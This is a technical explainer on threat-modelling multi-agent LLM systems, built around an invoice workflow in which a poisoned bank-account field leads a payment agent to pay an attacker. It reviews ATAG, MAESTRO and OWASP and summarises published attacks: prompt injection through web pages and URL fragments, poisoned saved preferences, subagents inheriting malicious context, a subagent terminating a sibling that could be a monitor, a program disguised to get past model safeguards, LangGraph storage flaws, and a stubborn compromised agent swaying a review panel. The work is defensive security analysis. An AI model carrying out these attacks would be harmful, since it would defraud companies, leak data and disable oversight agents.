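But the fall from 20 to 6 overstates the improvement. All four remaining agents still have "send money" among their effective permissions, and the path used for the theft is still open.

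The analyst ranks the paths by the worst permission they lead to, so paths to the Payer come first. The most serious is the direct path from the Reader through `bank_account`, because the Reader processes strangers' emails and `bank_account` determines where the money goes. The Reviewer must still approve, but it will usually approve a plausible invoice from a known supplier.

The path from the Researcher through the Reviewer is less serious. A hostile web page could help get a doubtful invoice approved, but it couldn't change the account number, so the thief would also have to send an email. The Reviewer's path to the Payer is the least exposed of the three because the Reviewer reads nothing directly from outside the company.

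Schneider calls such a connection between the most exposed agent and the most privileged one a "trust bridge", and suggests looking for choke points, where a single control covers many paths for little effort. Here the choke point is the Payer. A rule that compares the account number with one a person has confirmed would probably protect the company against this theft better than the whole redesign did. The arrow from the Reader would remain, because the Payer would still read `amount`, and an attacker could have the right supplier overpaid.

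The redesign also makes the system less flexible. The Coordinator could handle a credit note, ask for a second round of research, or skip the research for a familiar supplier. The fixed code has no branch for these cases, so it must hand them to a person. This is a small drawback if these cases are rare.

The company could restore some flexibility by letting the Reviewer send questions back to the Reader. The Reader would then read a field the Reviewer writes. This one arrow would put the Reader, the Researcher and the Reviewer in a cycle and raise the number of reachable pairs from 6 to 9. It would also once again let a hostile web page influence the agent that opens the mailbox. A safer version might let the Reviewer choose from a short list of fixed questions, which keeps the arrow but limits what the Reviewer can send.

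### What existing methods record about shared state

Attack graphs come closest to this procedure among the published methods. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, a tool that generates graphs of multi-step attacks on computer networks. The analyst enters facts about the system, and MulVAL applies rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, the attacker achieves this result". The result of one rule can be a condition of another, and a chain of these steps is an attack path. Because a rule can require several conditions, the method can represent a harm that needs contributions from two agents, which a plain graph of arrows can't.

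ATAG has one kind of fact for direct communication between agents, including communication through short-term or long-term memory, and another, `dataFlow`, for indirect exchange through a shared resource. An analyst could enter the Reader's influence on the Payer as a `dataFlow` fact. But the fact lists only the two agents, a data type and a channel, and not the field or who is allowed to write to it, so the analyst would need the read/write table to know which facts to enter.

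Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on two applications built with CrewAI and GPT-4o-mini. The first is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. An instruction injected into the user's request sends the second agent to a malicious travel blog, and the third agent then includes a place the attacker chose in the itinerary.

The second application answers emails. The attacker's first email gets the agent that categorises messages to include its hidden instructions in its output, and the drafting agent then mails that output back to the attacker. A later email gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with their senders, subjects and opening characters.

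ATAG's graphs contained both attacks, so the notation can express them. This result is weaker evidence that the tool would find an attack nobody had thought of, because the researchers wrote rules for these scenarios. They leave larger systems to future work.

ATAG's risk scores are also a poor fit for the invoice workflow. An agent's score is its number of interactions multiplied by a published success rate for attacks on its model. In the redesigned workflow, the Payer, the only agent that can send money, has two interactions, while the Reader and Reviewer have three each. The Payer would therefore tie with the Researcher for the lowest estimated impact. The success rates come from a database of 44 records on 37 model versions, and they go out of date as developers release new models. Ranking paths by the permission at their end avoids these problems, but it doesn't account for how likely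 an attack is to succeed.

MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names them as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst splits the system into these layers, lists the threats to each, and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The next steps are to assess the risks, plan controls, and keep monitoring.

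Shared state fits best in the data operations layer, next to databases and document stores. The threats listed for that layer include poisoning and tampering. None of the six steps includes recording which agent writes a value and which reads it. For multi-agent systems, Huang lists attacks on communication channels and on agents' identities, and recommends secure protocols, mutual authentication and input validation. Authentication would not have prevented the invoice theft, because the false account number came from the real Reader. Input validation would have helped only if it compared the number with a reliable source.

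MAESTRO is more useful for finding what the read/write table leaves out. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks in through the container infrastructure an agent runs on and plants malicious data in the agent's data store, which poisons the model's next update. An analyst who listed only agents and fields would miss the container. Going through MAESTRO's seven layers after filling in the table is a reasonable way to look for missing rows.

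*Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies OWASP's catalogue of threats to AI agents to multi-agent systems and combines it with MAESTRO's layers. An online playbook based on the guide, *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, covers shared state more explicitly than Huang's article. It warns that race conditions and inconsistent state become security problems when an attacker can influence timing or ordering, and that attackers may modify shared memory stores. It also notes that it is hard to trace which agent contributed which step to a decision.

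These are good reasons to draw a graph of reads and writes, but a list of risks doesn't show how to draw one. One of the playbook's worked examples, on expense claims, is close to the invoice workflow but has only one agent. The case studies are plausible scenarios rather than accounts of real incidents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists unsafe escalation through delegation and covert coordination between agents among the failures that the OWASP guide does not model adequately.

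Any threat model goes out of date when a developer adds a field or gives an agent a new tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool, TITO, that builds MAESTRO's classification into the automated checks on new code. A script could likewise rebuild a read/write table after every change and report any new path to the Payer, if a schema declares the fields and the code enforces each agent's access to them.

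### How well do existing frameworks cover multi-agent threats?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security and governance frameworks with a list of 193 multi-agent threats. They had drawn up the list using a generative model, which they prompted to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single models. A certified specialist in agent systems did an initial review of the candidates.

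In the comparison, each framework gets a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct, specific countermeasure. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, with 65.3% for its top-ten list of risks in agent applications, not for the multi-agent guide. Only 14.5% of the items received a 3, so most of the coverage is indirect. ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for autonomous agents, and a toolkit from the US Department of Defense both scored 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, scored 52.8%, and the lowest-ranked framework scored 6.2%.

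The weakest category was non-determinism, the problems that arise because a model can respond differently to the same input. It averaged 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. Memory poisoning had the highest average, 1.578, which is only slightly closer to moderate guidance than to minimal.

The paper also claims in its abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category. This contradicts its own figures, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the items must cover at least 65.3% of the items in some category. In its results section, the paper makes the more defensible claim that no category's average reached 1.6, the level at which the researchers consider most frameworks to give meaningful coverage.

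The ranking of categories depends heavily on what the list contains. Five items scored the minimum in every framework. Two concern non-determinism in Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, planning algorithms that the invoice workflow doesn't use. Another is a catch-all item for "other" ways to exploit trust between agents, which a framework could hardly cover by name.

Using a model to generate threats made such a long list possible, but makes the percentages harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues state that the items are plausible attacks derived from system descriptions, not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product. Asking the model to explain what was new about each threat may have led it to overstate how much some of them depend on having multiple agents. One entry concerns hijacked keyboard shortcuts on an approval screen, which would also be a problem with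 a single agent. In another, 45 agents pass customers' queries around among themselves at a hypothetical cost of $1.84 million a year, with no attacker involved.

Every item counts equally in the coverage figure, whether it describes the theft of money or a wasteful hand-off. The 65.3% therefore measures how closely OWASP's list matches this taxonomy, not how much of a company's risk the list would remove.

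The taxonomy is more useful to an analyst who already has a graph and a path to investigate. For the path from the Reader to the Payer, one relevant entry describes an agent that finds an account number in a shared conversation and can't tell whether an earlier agent validated it. The invoice company can check whether anything in the record shows the Payer where `bank_account` came from.

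## How does one agent's bad write reach agents with other permissions?

In the invoice theft, every step between the Reader and the Payer works as designed, but the account number reaches the Payer without a record of where it came from. Suppose the attacker's invoice is for 4,200 euros and gives an account ending in 7731.

1. The Reader's model receives the whole email, including the sender's address and the wording of the message. It returns a supplier number, an account number and an amount.
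2. The code around the model copies these three values into a partial update. The schema has no field for the sender's address, so the code discards it.
3. The orchestration layer merges the update. Under the default rule, the new account number replaces whatever `bank_account` held before.
4. After the Reviewer approves the invoice, the orchestration layer builds the Payer's prompt from `amount`, `bank_account` and `approval`. The prompt gives the number ending in 7731 as the account to pay.
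5. The Payer's model requests the payment, and the code carries it out with the company's banking credentials. The bank receives a valid order from its customer.

The number enters in the first step as a claim in a stranger's email, and by the fourth it is an unchecked entry in the company's own record. Trail of Bits describes agents in such a chain as confused deputies "laundering malicious data from other agents".

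### Five kinds of corruption

A false account number is only one kind of bad write. The table lists five kinds and the assumption that each one exploits.

| Kind | Example in the invoice workflow | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a data field | `supplier_notes` tells the Reviewer to approve any amount | The note only describes the supplier |
| False fact | `bank_account` holds the attacker's account | Someone has confirmed the account |
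| Changed routing field | `next_step` names the Payer before the Reviewer has run | The earlier steps are complete |
| Forged approval or author | The Reader writes "yes" in `approval` | The Reviewer wrote the approval |
| Deleted warning | A later write blanks a note about fake invoices | The Researcher found nothing wrong |

An instruction needs a field that can hold text, but declaring a field as a number may not keep text out, because some declarations are never enforced. In LangGraph, a developer can define the state with Pydantic, a Python library that validates values, or with lighter types that don't. LangChain recommends the lighter types for performance, and its ready-made agent constructor accepts only one of those lighter types. A sentence could therefore end up in a number field such as `amount` unless the developer adds a check.

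A false fact contains no instruction for an injection filter to detect. The Reader can also plant one by writing only to its own three fields.

In the original workflow, an attacker can change the routing by misleading the Coordinator, for example with a note saying that this supplier's invoices need no review. LangGraph also allows a more direct method, because a node or tool can return a `Command` that both updates the state and names the next node. LangChain warns that the node's fixed edges still run when this happens. If the Reader had a fixed edge to the Reviewer and a malicious tool returned a command naming the Payer, the Reviewer and the Payer would both run. The Payer might stop if `approval` were empty, but if the company handled several invoices in one thread, the field might still contain a "yes" from the previous invoice.

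Deleting a warning is easy under the default merge rule, since any new value replaces the old one. Making the field append-only only partly protects it, because LangGraph's `Overwrite` wrapper bypasses a field's merge rule and can clear a list. According to LangChain, LangGraph's standard function for merging messages is "append-only" unless a new message has the same ID as an old one, in which case it updates the old one. A malicious package that supplies the node's code can use both features, but an attacker who only steers a model's text can use either one only if the surrounding code allows it.

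### Does the framework verify who wrote a field?

LangGraph records which node wrote a value but doesn't check whether that node should have written it. The sample output in LangChain's *Checkpointers* shows that each checkpoint's metadata lists the writes of the node that just ran, so if the Reader wrote to `approval`, an investigator could find out afterwards. But the metadata is separate from the state's values, so a Payer that receives only the values sees "yes" but can't see which node wrote it.

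The record of authorship can also be wrong, because an operator can attribute a manual edit to any node. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that the run then resumes from that node's successors, and suggests naming a later node to skip steps. In the fixed-order version of the workflow, an edit attributed to the Reviewer would send the run straight to the Payer. An agent can't normally make such an edit, but an administrator's page or a plugin with access to the graph could. An auditor can still recognise a manual edit, because the metadata lists its source as "update" rather than the "loop" of an ordinary step.

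In *ShadowCart*, Mussiba (2026) says that AutoGen and CrewAI also don't verify whether the sender of an update is authorised to write the fields being updated. This fits Khan's finding that neither framework assigns ownership of writes.

Mussiba's demonstration resembles the invoice theft. A LangGraph shopping system has a coordinating agent, a search agent and a checkout agent connected to a mock payment service. The search agent comes from a malicious package. It returns genuine results in its first three sessions, then replaces the seller's account and the shipping address from the fourth onwards. All five orders were reported as successful, but the payments for the last two went to the attacker. The attack needed no prompt injection because the attacker had written the search agent's code.

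Mussiba then added three rules. An agent may write only to its authorised fields, the seller's account must be on a trusted list, and the shipping address must match the user's usual one. With these rules, the system blocked both fraudulent orders. The violations it reported came from the seller and address rules, not the authorised-fields rule. The search agent was allowed to write search results, which included the seller's account. The Reader's false number in `bank_account` would also pass the authorised-fields rule.

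Five scripted orders can show only that the mechanism works. Mussiba acknowledges that an attacker who knew about the trusted list could register a plausible seller account in advance.

### Demonstrations of longer chains

The pajaMAS demonstrations, which Trail of Bits released in July 2025, show how a bad write can spread further and take effect later. They use Google's Agent Development Kit, and most start from the same system, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to a web agent and a code agent. The simplest demonstration reproduces Triedman and colleagues' attack, in which content from a hostile web page passes through the web agent to the code agent, which runs the attacker's program.

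In a second demonstration, the web agent can save the user's preferences. The user asks it to open a page that presents an instruction as a preference, and the agent saves the instruction, with no immediate harm. Later, the user asks about a different page that contains some code. The saved instruction leads the web agent to send this code to the code agent without asking for confirmation. The attack works because the system treats a stored preference as if it came from the user. Inspecting the second page alone wouldn't explain the behaviour, because the instruction came from the first.

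Trail of Bits recommends restricting such a memory to a few predefined values. A weather assistant, for instance, needs to store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". The invoice company could do the same with a supplier's preferred currency, but not with the Researcher's free-text notes.

Another demonstration uses the poisoned preference to leak private data. The web agent saves the preference, opens medical records, and then visits a page with unfinished code. It completes the code using the records and passes it to the code agent, which sends the data out. Restricting what the code agent's programs can do to the machine wouldn't prevent this leak if they still had internet access.

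Another attack uses a cycle in which the code agent can create web pages, and the web agent can read them and call the code agent. The first hostile page gets the code agent to run a program that serves a second page on the user's machine. The code agent then asks the web agent to visit the second page, which plants the lasting preference. From then on, the web agent sends any code it finds on a web page to the code agent. An analyst who had listed only the fields of the shared record would have missed this cycle, because the code agent influences the web agent through a web page.

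Trail of Bits also shows a check that fails because of where it is placed. The web agent has a tool that uses a model to inspect incoming web content, but the attack hides its instruction after the "#" in the web address the user pastes, which the tool doesn't inspect. Trail of Bits therefore recommends putting security checks in the orchestration layer, where they can cover every agent and every source. It adds that asking an agent whether its input has passed a check is not a substitute, because a manipulated agent can answer falsely.

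These are working examples without success rates, so they don't indicate how often such attacks would succeed.

### Why corruption lasts

By default, each LangGraph checkpoint holds the full value of every field. A run of the fixed-order invoice workflow leaves six checkpoints. If the Reader writes a false account number and nobody corrects it, the last four checkpoints contain the false number.

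An operator who notices the error can correct the latest version, but the four older copies still contain the false number, and anyone who resumes the run from one of them brings it back.

Fields that accumulate entries are harder to correct. LangChain explains that a manual edit goes through the same merge rule as an agent's write. If `supplier_notes` were a list, the operator's correction would be added alongside the false note, and the Reviewer would read both. To remove the false note, the operator would have to replace the entire list. The same happens in a group chat, where a retraction appears further down the conversation and every agent still sees the original message. An append-only history makes it harder for an attacker to delete a warning, but it also makes it harder for the company to remove false entries.

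Restarting after a crash may preserve the corruption too. If the Reader and another agent run in the same super-step and the other agent fails, LangGraph keeps the Reader's finished write and doesn't rerun the Reader when the operator resumes. If the developer has turned on caching, LangGraph can also reuse a node's earlier result when the input is the same, so rerunning the Researcher might return the same poisoned note.

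A shared memory store carries bad data from one invoice to the next. Deleting a thread removes that thread's checkpoints and writes, but later threads can still read a false supplier note in a separate store. Adding a correct note may not be enough to correct this. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the memory system retrieves it more readily.

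### Copies given to new agents

Some systems let an agent create subagents while it works. A subagent needs context, and the easiest way to provide it is to copy the parent's. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, study what happens if the parent's context already contains malicious text. They assume that a known attack, such as prompt injection, has compromised one agent, and ask whether the harm can spread. They also assume that the attacker has no direct access to the server or to the agents' configuration.

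Their model distinguishes two kinds of subagent. A session-based one keeps a continuing conversation with a user or its parent. A task-oriented one starts from a prompt written for its role, does one job and returns the result. They state three invariants for a system of parents and subagents:

- *Termination scope.* An agent may terminate another only if it has permission to terminate agents and is the other's parent or the main agent.
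- *Memory isolation.* A subagent's memory may contain only what its setting allows, which is all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.
- *Resource access.* A subagent may use only the tools and services assigned to its role.

The second invariant is weaker than it looks because it limits how much a subagent inherits without requiring that the material be trustworthy. If the setting is to inherit everything, a subagent that receives all of its parent's memory satisfies the invariant, even when that memory contains an attacker's instruction.

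Cai and colleagues examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw and two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. They found four weaknesses, which don't affect all three equally.

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents inherit too much memory | Yes, the parent's full context | Limited to what the parent includes at the start |
| No limit on tools by role | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
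| Parent's and subagent's memories diverge | Yes | Yes |
| A subagent can terminate its sibling | Yes | No, because they lack session-based subagents |

The working attacks were on OpenClaw, mostly with default settings but with command-line access enabled. For the first weakness, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the subagent, but its copied context included the rule, so when it received the word, it read the file and reported the contents.

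For the second weakness, a subagent made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. For the fourth, a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices followed an instruction in a message to terminate a sibling that was tracking the prices. In a real system, the sibling could be an agent that monitors the others for misconduct.

All four attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement. Their claim about the framework is well supported, since OpenClaw hands over the context and the tools whichever model it runs. But the claim about changing the model is too strong. The researchers disguised their program as an audio file to get round the model vendor's safeguards, so the model did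 make the attack harder. They also report no success rates, which would be needed to compare models.

### Why cleaning the parent is not enough

Because of the third weakness, removing malicious text from a parent may come too late. Let *m*(*a*) be the parent's memory, *m*(*b*) the subagent's memory, and *ε* the malicious text. The parent creates the subagent at time *t*₀, and someone removes *ε* from *m*(*a*) at a later time *t*₁.

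At *t*₀: *ε* is in *m*(*a*), and *m*(*b*) is a copy of *m*(*a*), so *ε* is in *m*(*b*)

At *t*₁: *ε* is no longer in *m*(*a*), but it is still in *m*(*b*)

The result follows from copying memory without updating the copy. Suppose the invoice company lets the Researcher create a helper for slow searches of company registers. At 10:00 the Researcher reads a false claim on a hostile web page, and at 10:01 it starts the helper with a copy of its context. At 10:05 a filter finds the hostile text and removes it from the Researcher's context. The helper still has its copy, so the report it returns at 10:20 may reintroduce the claim. The helper also doesn't receive new instructions given to the Researcher, such as one from the company at 10:05 to stop trusting a certain website.

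Giving the helper less of the Researcher's memory would make it less likely to receive the hostile text, but wouldn't help after the text arrived. A framework therefore needs to limit what a subagent inherits and be able to withdraw it later.

Cai and colleagues' experiment on this weakness tested a related case. The main agent read a shared file marked as safe and recorded that it had verified it. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the file to "compromised". The verification stayed on record because the main agent received no notice of the change. In the invoice workflow, the equivalent would be an approval that remains in force after someone replaces the approved account number.

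Nested graphs, like subagents, can produce stale copies. LangChain warns that when a developer places one LangGraph graph inside another, the outer graph may not see the inner graph's changes immediately.

### The proposed remedies

As a first remedy, Cai and colleagues propose a capability registry. When an agent creates a subagent, it registers the tools and powers that go with the subagent's role. It can't grant anything it lacks itself, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The framework compares every tool call with the registry and blocks any that isn't listed. If an agent tries to terminate a sibling, the framework holds the request until their shared parent confirms it.

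This would have stopped the subagent that ran the disguised program, provided its role didn't include running code. It wouldn't stop the invoice theft, because the Payer's role includes sending money.

The second remedy limits the memory a subagent inherits. The framework divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label, such as public, task-local or privileged. A new subagent receives only the segments at or below its role's clearance. The joke-telling subagent wouldn't have received the "popcorn" rule, because that segment would have been above its clearance.

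The protection depends on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. Even correct labels might not stop hostile text, because a sensitivity label determines who may see a piece of text, not whether anyone should trust it. Text from a public web page would most naturally be labelled "public", the lowest level, so every subagent would receive it, including any instruction an attacker had put there. The remedy is better suited to keeping a parent's secrets from its subagents than to protecting the subagents from hostile text. To protect them, the framework would need integrity labels, which mark how far each source is trusted.

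The third remedy is a shared log that agents can add to but not edit. When a parent removes a segment from its own memory, it adds an entry that revokes the segment. Before using a segment *c* it received at *t*₀, the subagent checks the log:

*c* is valid if the log contains no entry revoking *c*'s segment at a time later than *t*₀

In the example above, the log would record the filter's removal of the hostile text at 10:05, and the helper would find that entry before using its copy. The protection is still unreliable if it depends on the helper's model to act on what the check finds. Cai and colleagues describe a stronger form, in which the framework does the check itself and rejects any write based on an outdated version of a resource.

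Revocation works only after someone has detected the bad text, and it covers only the segments named in the log entry. If the helper has summarised the web page in its own notes, the summary is a new segment, and revoking the original doesn't affect it. The parent decides what to revoke, so a compromised parent could revoke a genuine warning. Cai and colleagues explain how each remedy would block the corresponding attack, but they report no tests with the remedies in place.

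### Flaws in the storage software

In the cases so far, the frameworks have worked as intended, and the corruption has come through an agent. Ordinary software flaws can also let an attacker tamper with the saved state without first influencing an agent. Several such flaws came to light in LangGraph's storage components in 2025 and 2026.

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws in LangGraph that an attacker could combine to take over a server. The first allowed SQL injection, in which text supplied by a user becomes part of a database command. It was in the component that saves checkpoints in an SQLite database. An application that let users filter a run's history could pass their text into the query, and an attacker could use this to add a fake checkpoint to the results. The second flaw was in how LangGraph turned a checkpoint's stored bytes back into Python objects. The bytes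 could specify a function for LangGraph to call, so loading the fake checkpoint ran the attacker's command. A third flaw allowed the same kind of injection in the component for Redis, another database.

The injection attacks worked only if a company ran LangGraph itself, used the SQLite or Redis component, and let users control the history filter. LangChain's managed service used a different database and was not vulnerable. Porat reported the flaws in November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection that December and the other two by March 2026.

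GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives a milder account of the loading flaw. According to the advisory, an attacker must already be able to change the stored checkpoints, which usually means a serious breach has already occurred, and there was no evidence of real attacks. The two accounts are compatible because Porat's SQL injection supplied the fake checkpoint through a query result, without changing the database, and LangChain had closed that route in SQLite by the time the advisory appeared. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a similar flaw in loading checkpoints stored as JSON, which also required write access to the store and was fixed in version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint package.

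Attackers may be able to obtain write access more easily in an agent system than in conventional software. If an agent can run commands on the machine that holds the checkpoint database, an attacker who compromises the agent might be able to edit the database. The threat model should therefore include the checkpoint database as a channel that such an agent can write to.

A flaw in LangGraph's long-term store required no such access. The store keeps items in namespaces, which are similar to folders. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-71433* (2026), the affected versions found a namespace by matching the beginning of its name, so a search for notes on supplier 17 could also return notes on supplier 170. The advisory treats this as a leak between users or customers. But if an agent acts on what it reads, a poisoned note about supplier 170 could also influence its review of supplier 17. A read/write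 table based on the design would not have shown this path.

A company can remove these flaws by installing the fixed versions, but an update won't stop the Payer from using an account number that the Reader was entitled to write. Check Point, the security company that published Porat's research, notes that an attacker who takes over a LangGraph server gains its passwords and keys, its past conversations and a way into the company's network. The company can then no longer assume that the orchestration layer is intact. It can't rely on the checkpoints or the metadata to reconstruct what happened, and it has to replace every password and key the server held.

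### What a clean rollback requires

Restoring a checkpoint takes one command, but getting rid of a bad write takes a good deal more. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, observe that rollback becomes much harder than in a single-agent system when shared memory is involved. Suppose the invoice company learns on Thursday that a hostile web page compromised the Researcher on Monday. It would need to:

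- **Find the first bad write.** The checkpoint metadata helps, but only if the company saved enough checkpoints. LangGraph has a faster mode that saves only when a run ends or pauses, which may leave no clean version between the Researcher's write and the Reviewer's. By default, a graph placed inside another also counts as a single step, so the operator can't return to a point within it.
- **Trace what came from it.** The Reviewer read the Researcher's note before approving, so the approval is suspect even though the Reviewer was sound. The same applies to anything later agents wrote after reading either one.
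- **Stop and replace the copies.** These include running subagents, notes in the shared memory store, cached results, and files or web pages that agents created.
- **Close the entry point.** Replaying Monday's run would send the Researcher back to the same web page. The company must block the page or remove the malicious tool first.
- **Mark the old checkpoints as unsafe.** The company will want to keep them as evidence, but an operator shouldn't be able to resume from one by mistake.

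If the company restores a checkpoint from before the Payer ran, `payment_record` becomes empty again, but the money is still gone. To avoid paying twice, the company should check the restored record against the bank statement before any agent resumes, and give each payment a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeat. Recovering the stolen money is up to the bank.

A rollback can also remove good data. Between Monday and Thursday, staff may have corrected a supplier's account number or added a warning about fraud. Restoring Monday's state would delete these changes. The more precisely the company can trace which entries depended on the bad write, the more of the later work it can keep.

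Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on persistent state in agents and found more focus on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability" and also list it as an attack surface in its own right. An attacker who could choose the checkpoint might restore an old account number or remove a recent warning without writing anything false. The threat model should therefore list permission to roll back alongside permission to send money.

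## How far can one compromised agent move the decisions of the others?

An attacker can also steer a system without misusing any permission. When agents settle a question by discussion, a compromised agent can argue for the wrong answer until the others accept it. The shared state then contains a false claim, as it did in the invoice theft, but this time honest agents have agreed to it.

Suppose the invoice company replaces its single Reviewer with a panel of six agents that discuss suspicious invoices over several rounds. Five of them think an invoice is fake, but the sixth is compromised and insists in every round that it is genuine. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from sociology to calculate how far such an agent can move the others.

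### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another. In the invoice example, each agent *i* has a belief *b*ᵢ(*t*) at round *t*, a number from 0 (certainly fake) to 1 (certainly genuine). Its belief in the next round is:

*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

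- *s*ᵢ is the agent's initial belief, before it has read anyone else's view.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight it keeps giving to that initial belief.
- αᵢ is its retention, which determines how much of the remaining weight goes to its own belief from the previous round.
- *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that agent *i* gives to neighbour *j*. These shares add up to 1.

The coefficients of the three terms also add up to 1, so each new belief is a weighted average of the agent's initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The agents only exchange messages in ordinary language and report their beliefs. The researchers fit the formula to those reports afterwards.

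If the honest agents have no stubbornness, one attacker that never changes its belief eventually brings every agent connected to it to that same belief. The attacker's position in the network then affects only how long this takes. If the honest agents have some stubbornness, the attacker's position also affects where their beliefs settle.

In this example, the attacker's belief stays at 1, and the five honest reviewers start at 0, with stubbornness 0.2, no retention and equal attention to every neighbour. Under the formula, each honest reviewer's new belief is then 0.8 times the average belief of its neighbours. The beliefs settle when applying this rule no longer changes them.

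**Attacker at the hub of a star.** The five others read only the attacker, so each settles at

*x* = 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

**All six connected.** Each honest agent reads the attacker and four honest agents:

*x* = 0.8 × (1 + 4*x*)/5 = 0.16 + 0.64*x*

0.36*x* = 0.16, so *x* = 0.44

**Attacker on a leaf of a star.** The honest hub, with belief *c*, reads the attacker and four honest leaves. Each of those leaves, with belief *l*, reads only the hub:

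*c* = 0.8 × (1 + 4*l*)/5 and *l* = 0.8*c*

*c* = 0.16 + 0.512*c*, so *c* = 0.328 and *l* = 0.262

average of the five = (0.328 + 4 × 0.262)/5 = 0.28

If a reviewer approves any invoice it considers more likely genuine than fake, an attacker at the hub gets all five approvals, and an attacker in either of the other two positions gets none. But the result for the fully connected panel is sensitive to stubbornness. Lowering stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the panel's belief that the invoice is genuine from 0.44 to 0.53, and all five reviewers would then approve it.

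### Do language models follow it?

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions with six language models, using 100 questions from a common-sense quiz and 100 on choosing the right software tool. They gave the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer and rebut the others. The attacker had no special access and could only send messages on its turn.

The attacker's success rate is the proportion of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, measured on questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. In groups of six, it averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 when all the agents were connected to each other and 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf. The formula predicts this order. The sizes aren't comparable with 0.80, 0.44 and 0.28, because those are degrees of belief for stubbornness values chosen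 to make the arithmetic easy.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also found that hubs are the best position for an attacker, on a much larger scale. It simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents agreeing on a convention, using behaviour extracted from four language models. In the most uneven networks, an attacker needed one-sixth as many committed agents to overturn the convention when placing them at the hubs rather than at random.

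The evidence for the formula itself is more mixed. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and task. When they fitted it to the rounds through the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still explained 77% to 97%. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also found a good fit for most models, but not for Mistral Large.

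Such figures can overstate how well a formula predicts beliefs, because beliefs often change little between rounds and a guess of "the same as last time" would also score well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, scored predictions of the changes instead. In groups of three agents diagnosing diseases, the Friedkin-Johnsen formula explained 30% to 37% of the variation in the changes it was fitted to, but only 4% to 12% in new runs. The agents' confidence in the correct diagnosis also sometimes rose above the level at which any of them had started. The formula rules this out, because an average of existing beliefs can never exceed the highest of them.

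One explanation is that a model is drawn towards a view it acquired in training, whatever opinion it starts with. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) studied networks of 30 agents debating climate change, vaccines and gun control in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. Including this pull in their formula for how opinions change reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The formula's measure of stubbornness, the weight on an agent's own initial opinion, never exceeded 0.04.

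A trained view can protect an agent only on subjects where it has one. A model may drift back towards the truth about vaccines after an attack, but it has no trained view about a supplier's account number. The honest reviewers may have little resistance on such questions, which would bring them closer to the case without stubbornness, where the attacker wins everywhere. This is an inference, because neither study included an attacker. The ordering of positions is better supported than the specific numbers the formula produces.

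### Three ways to limit the attacker's influence

Under the formula, a defender has three options: adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, and giving the suspect less attention. The table shows the honest reviewers' average belief when each option is applied to the invoice panel.

| Change to the panel | Attacker at hub | All connected | Attacker on leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
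| 12 agents instead of 6 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Stubbornness 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Attention to the attacker 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Two of the levers have no effect against an attacker at the hub, because the other agents receive messages from no other agent. This makes the Coordinator a concern in the original invoice workflow, since every other agent reads it.

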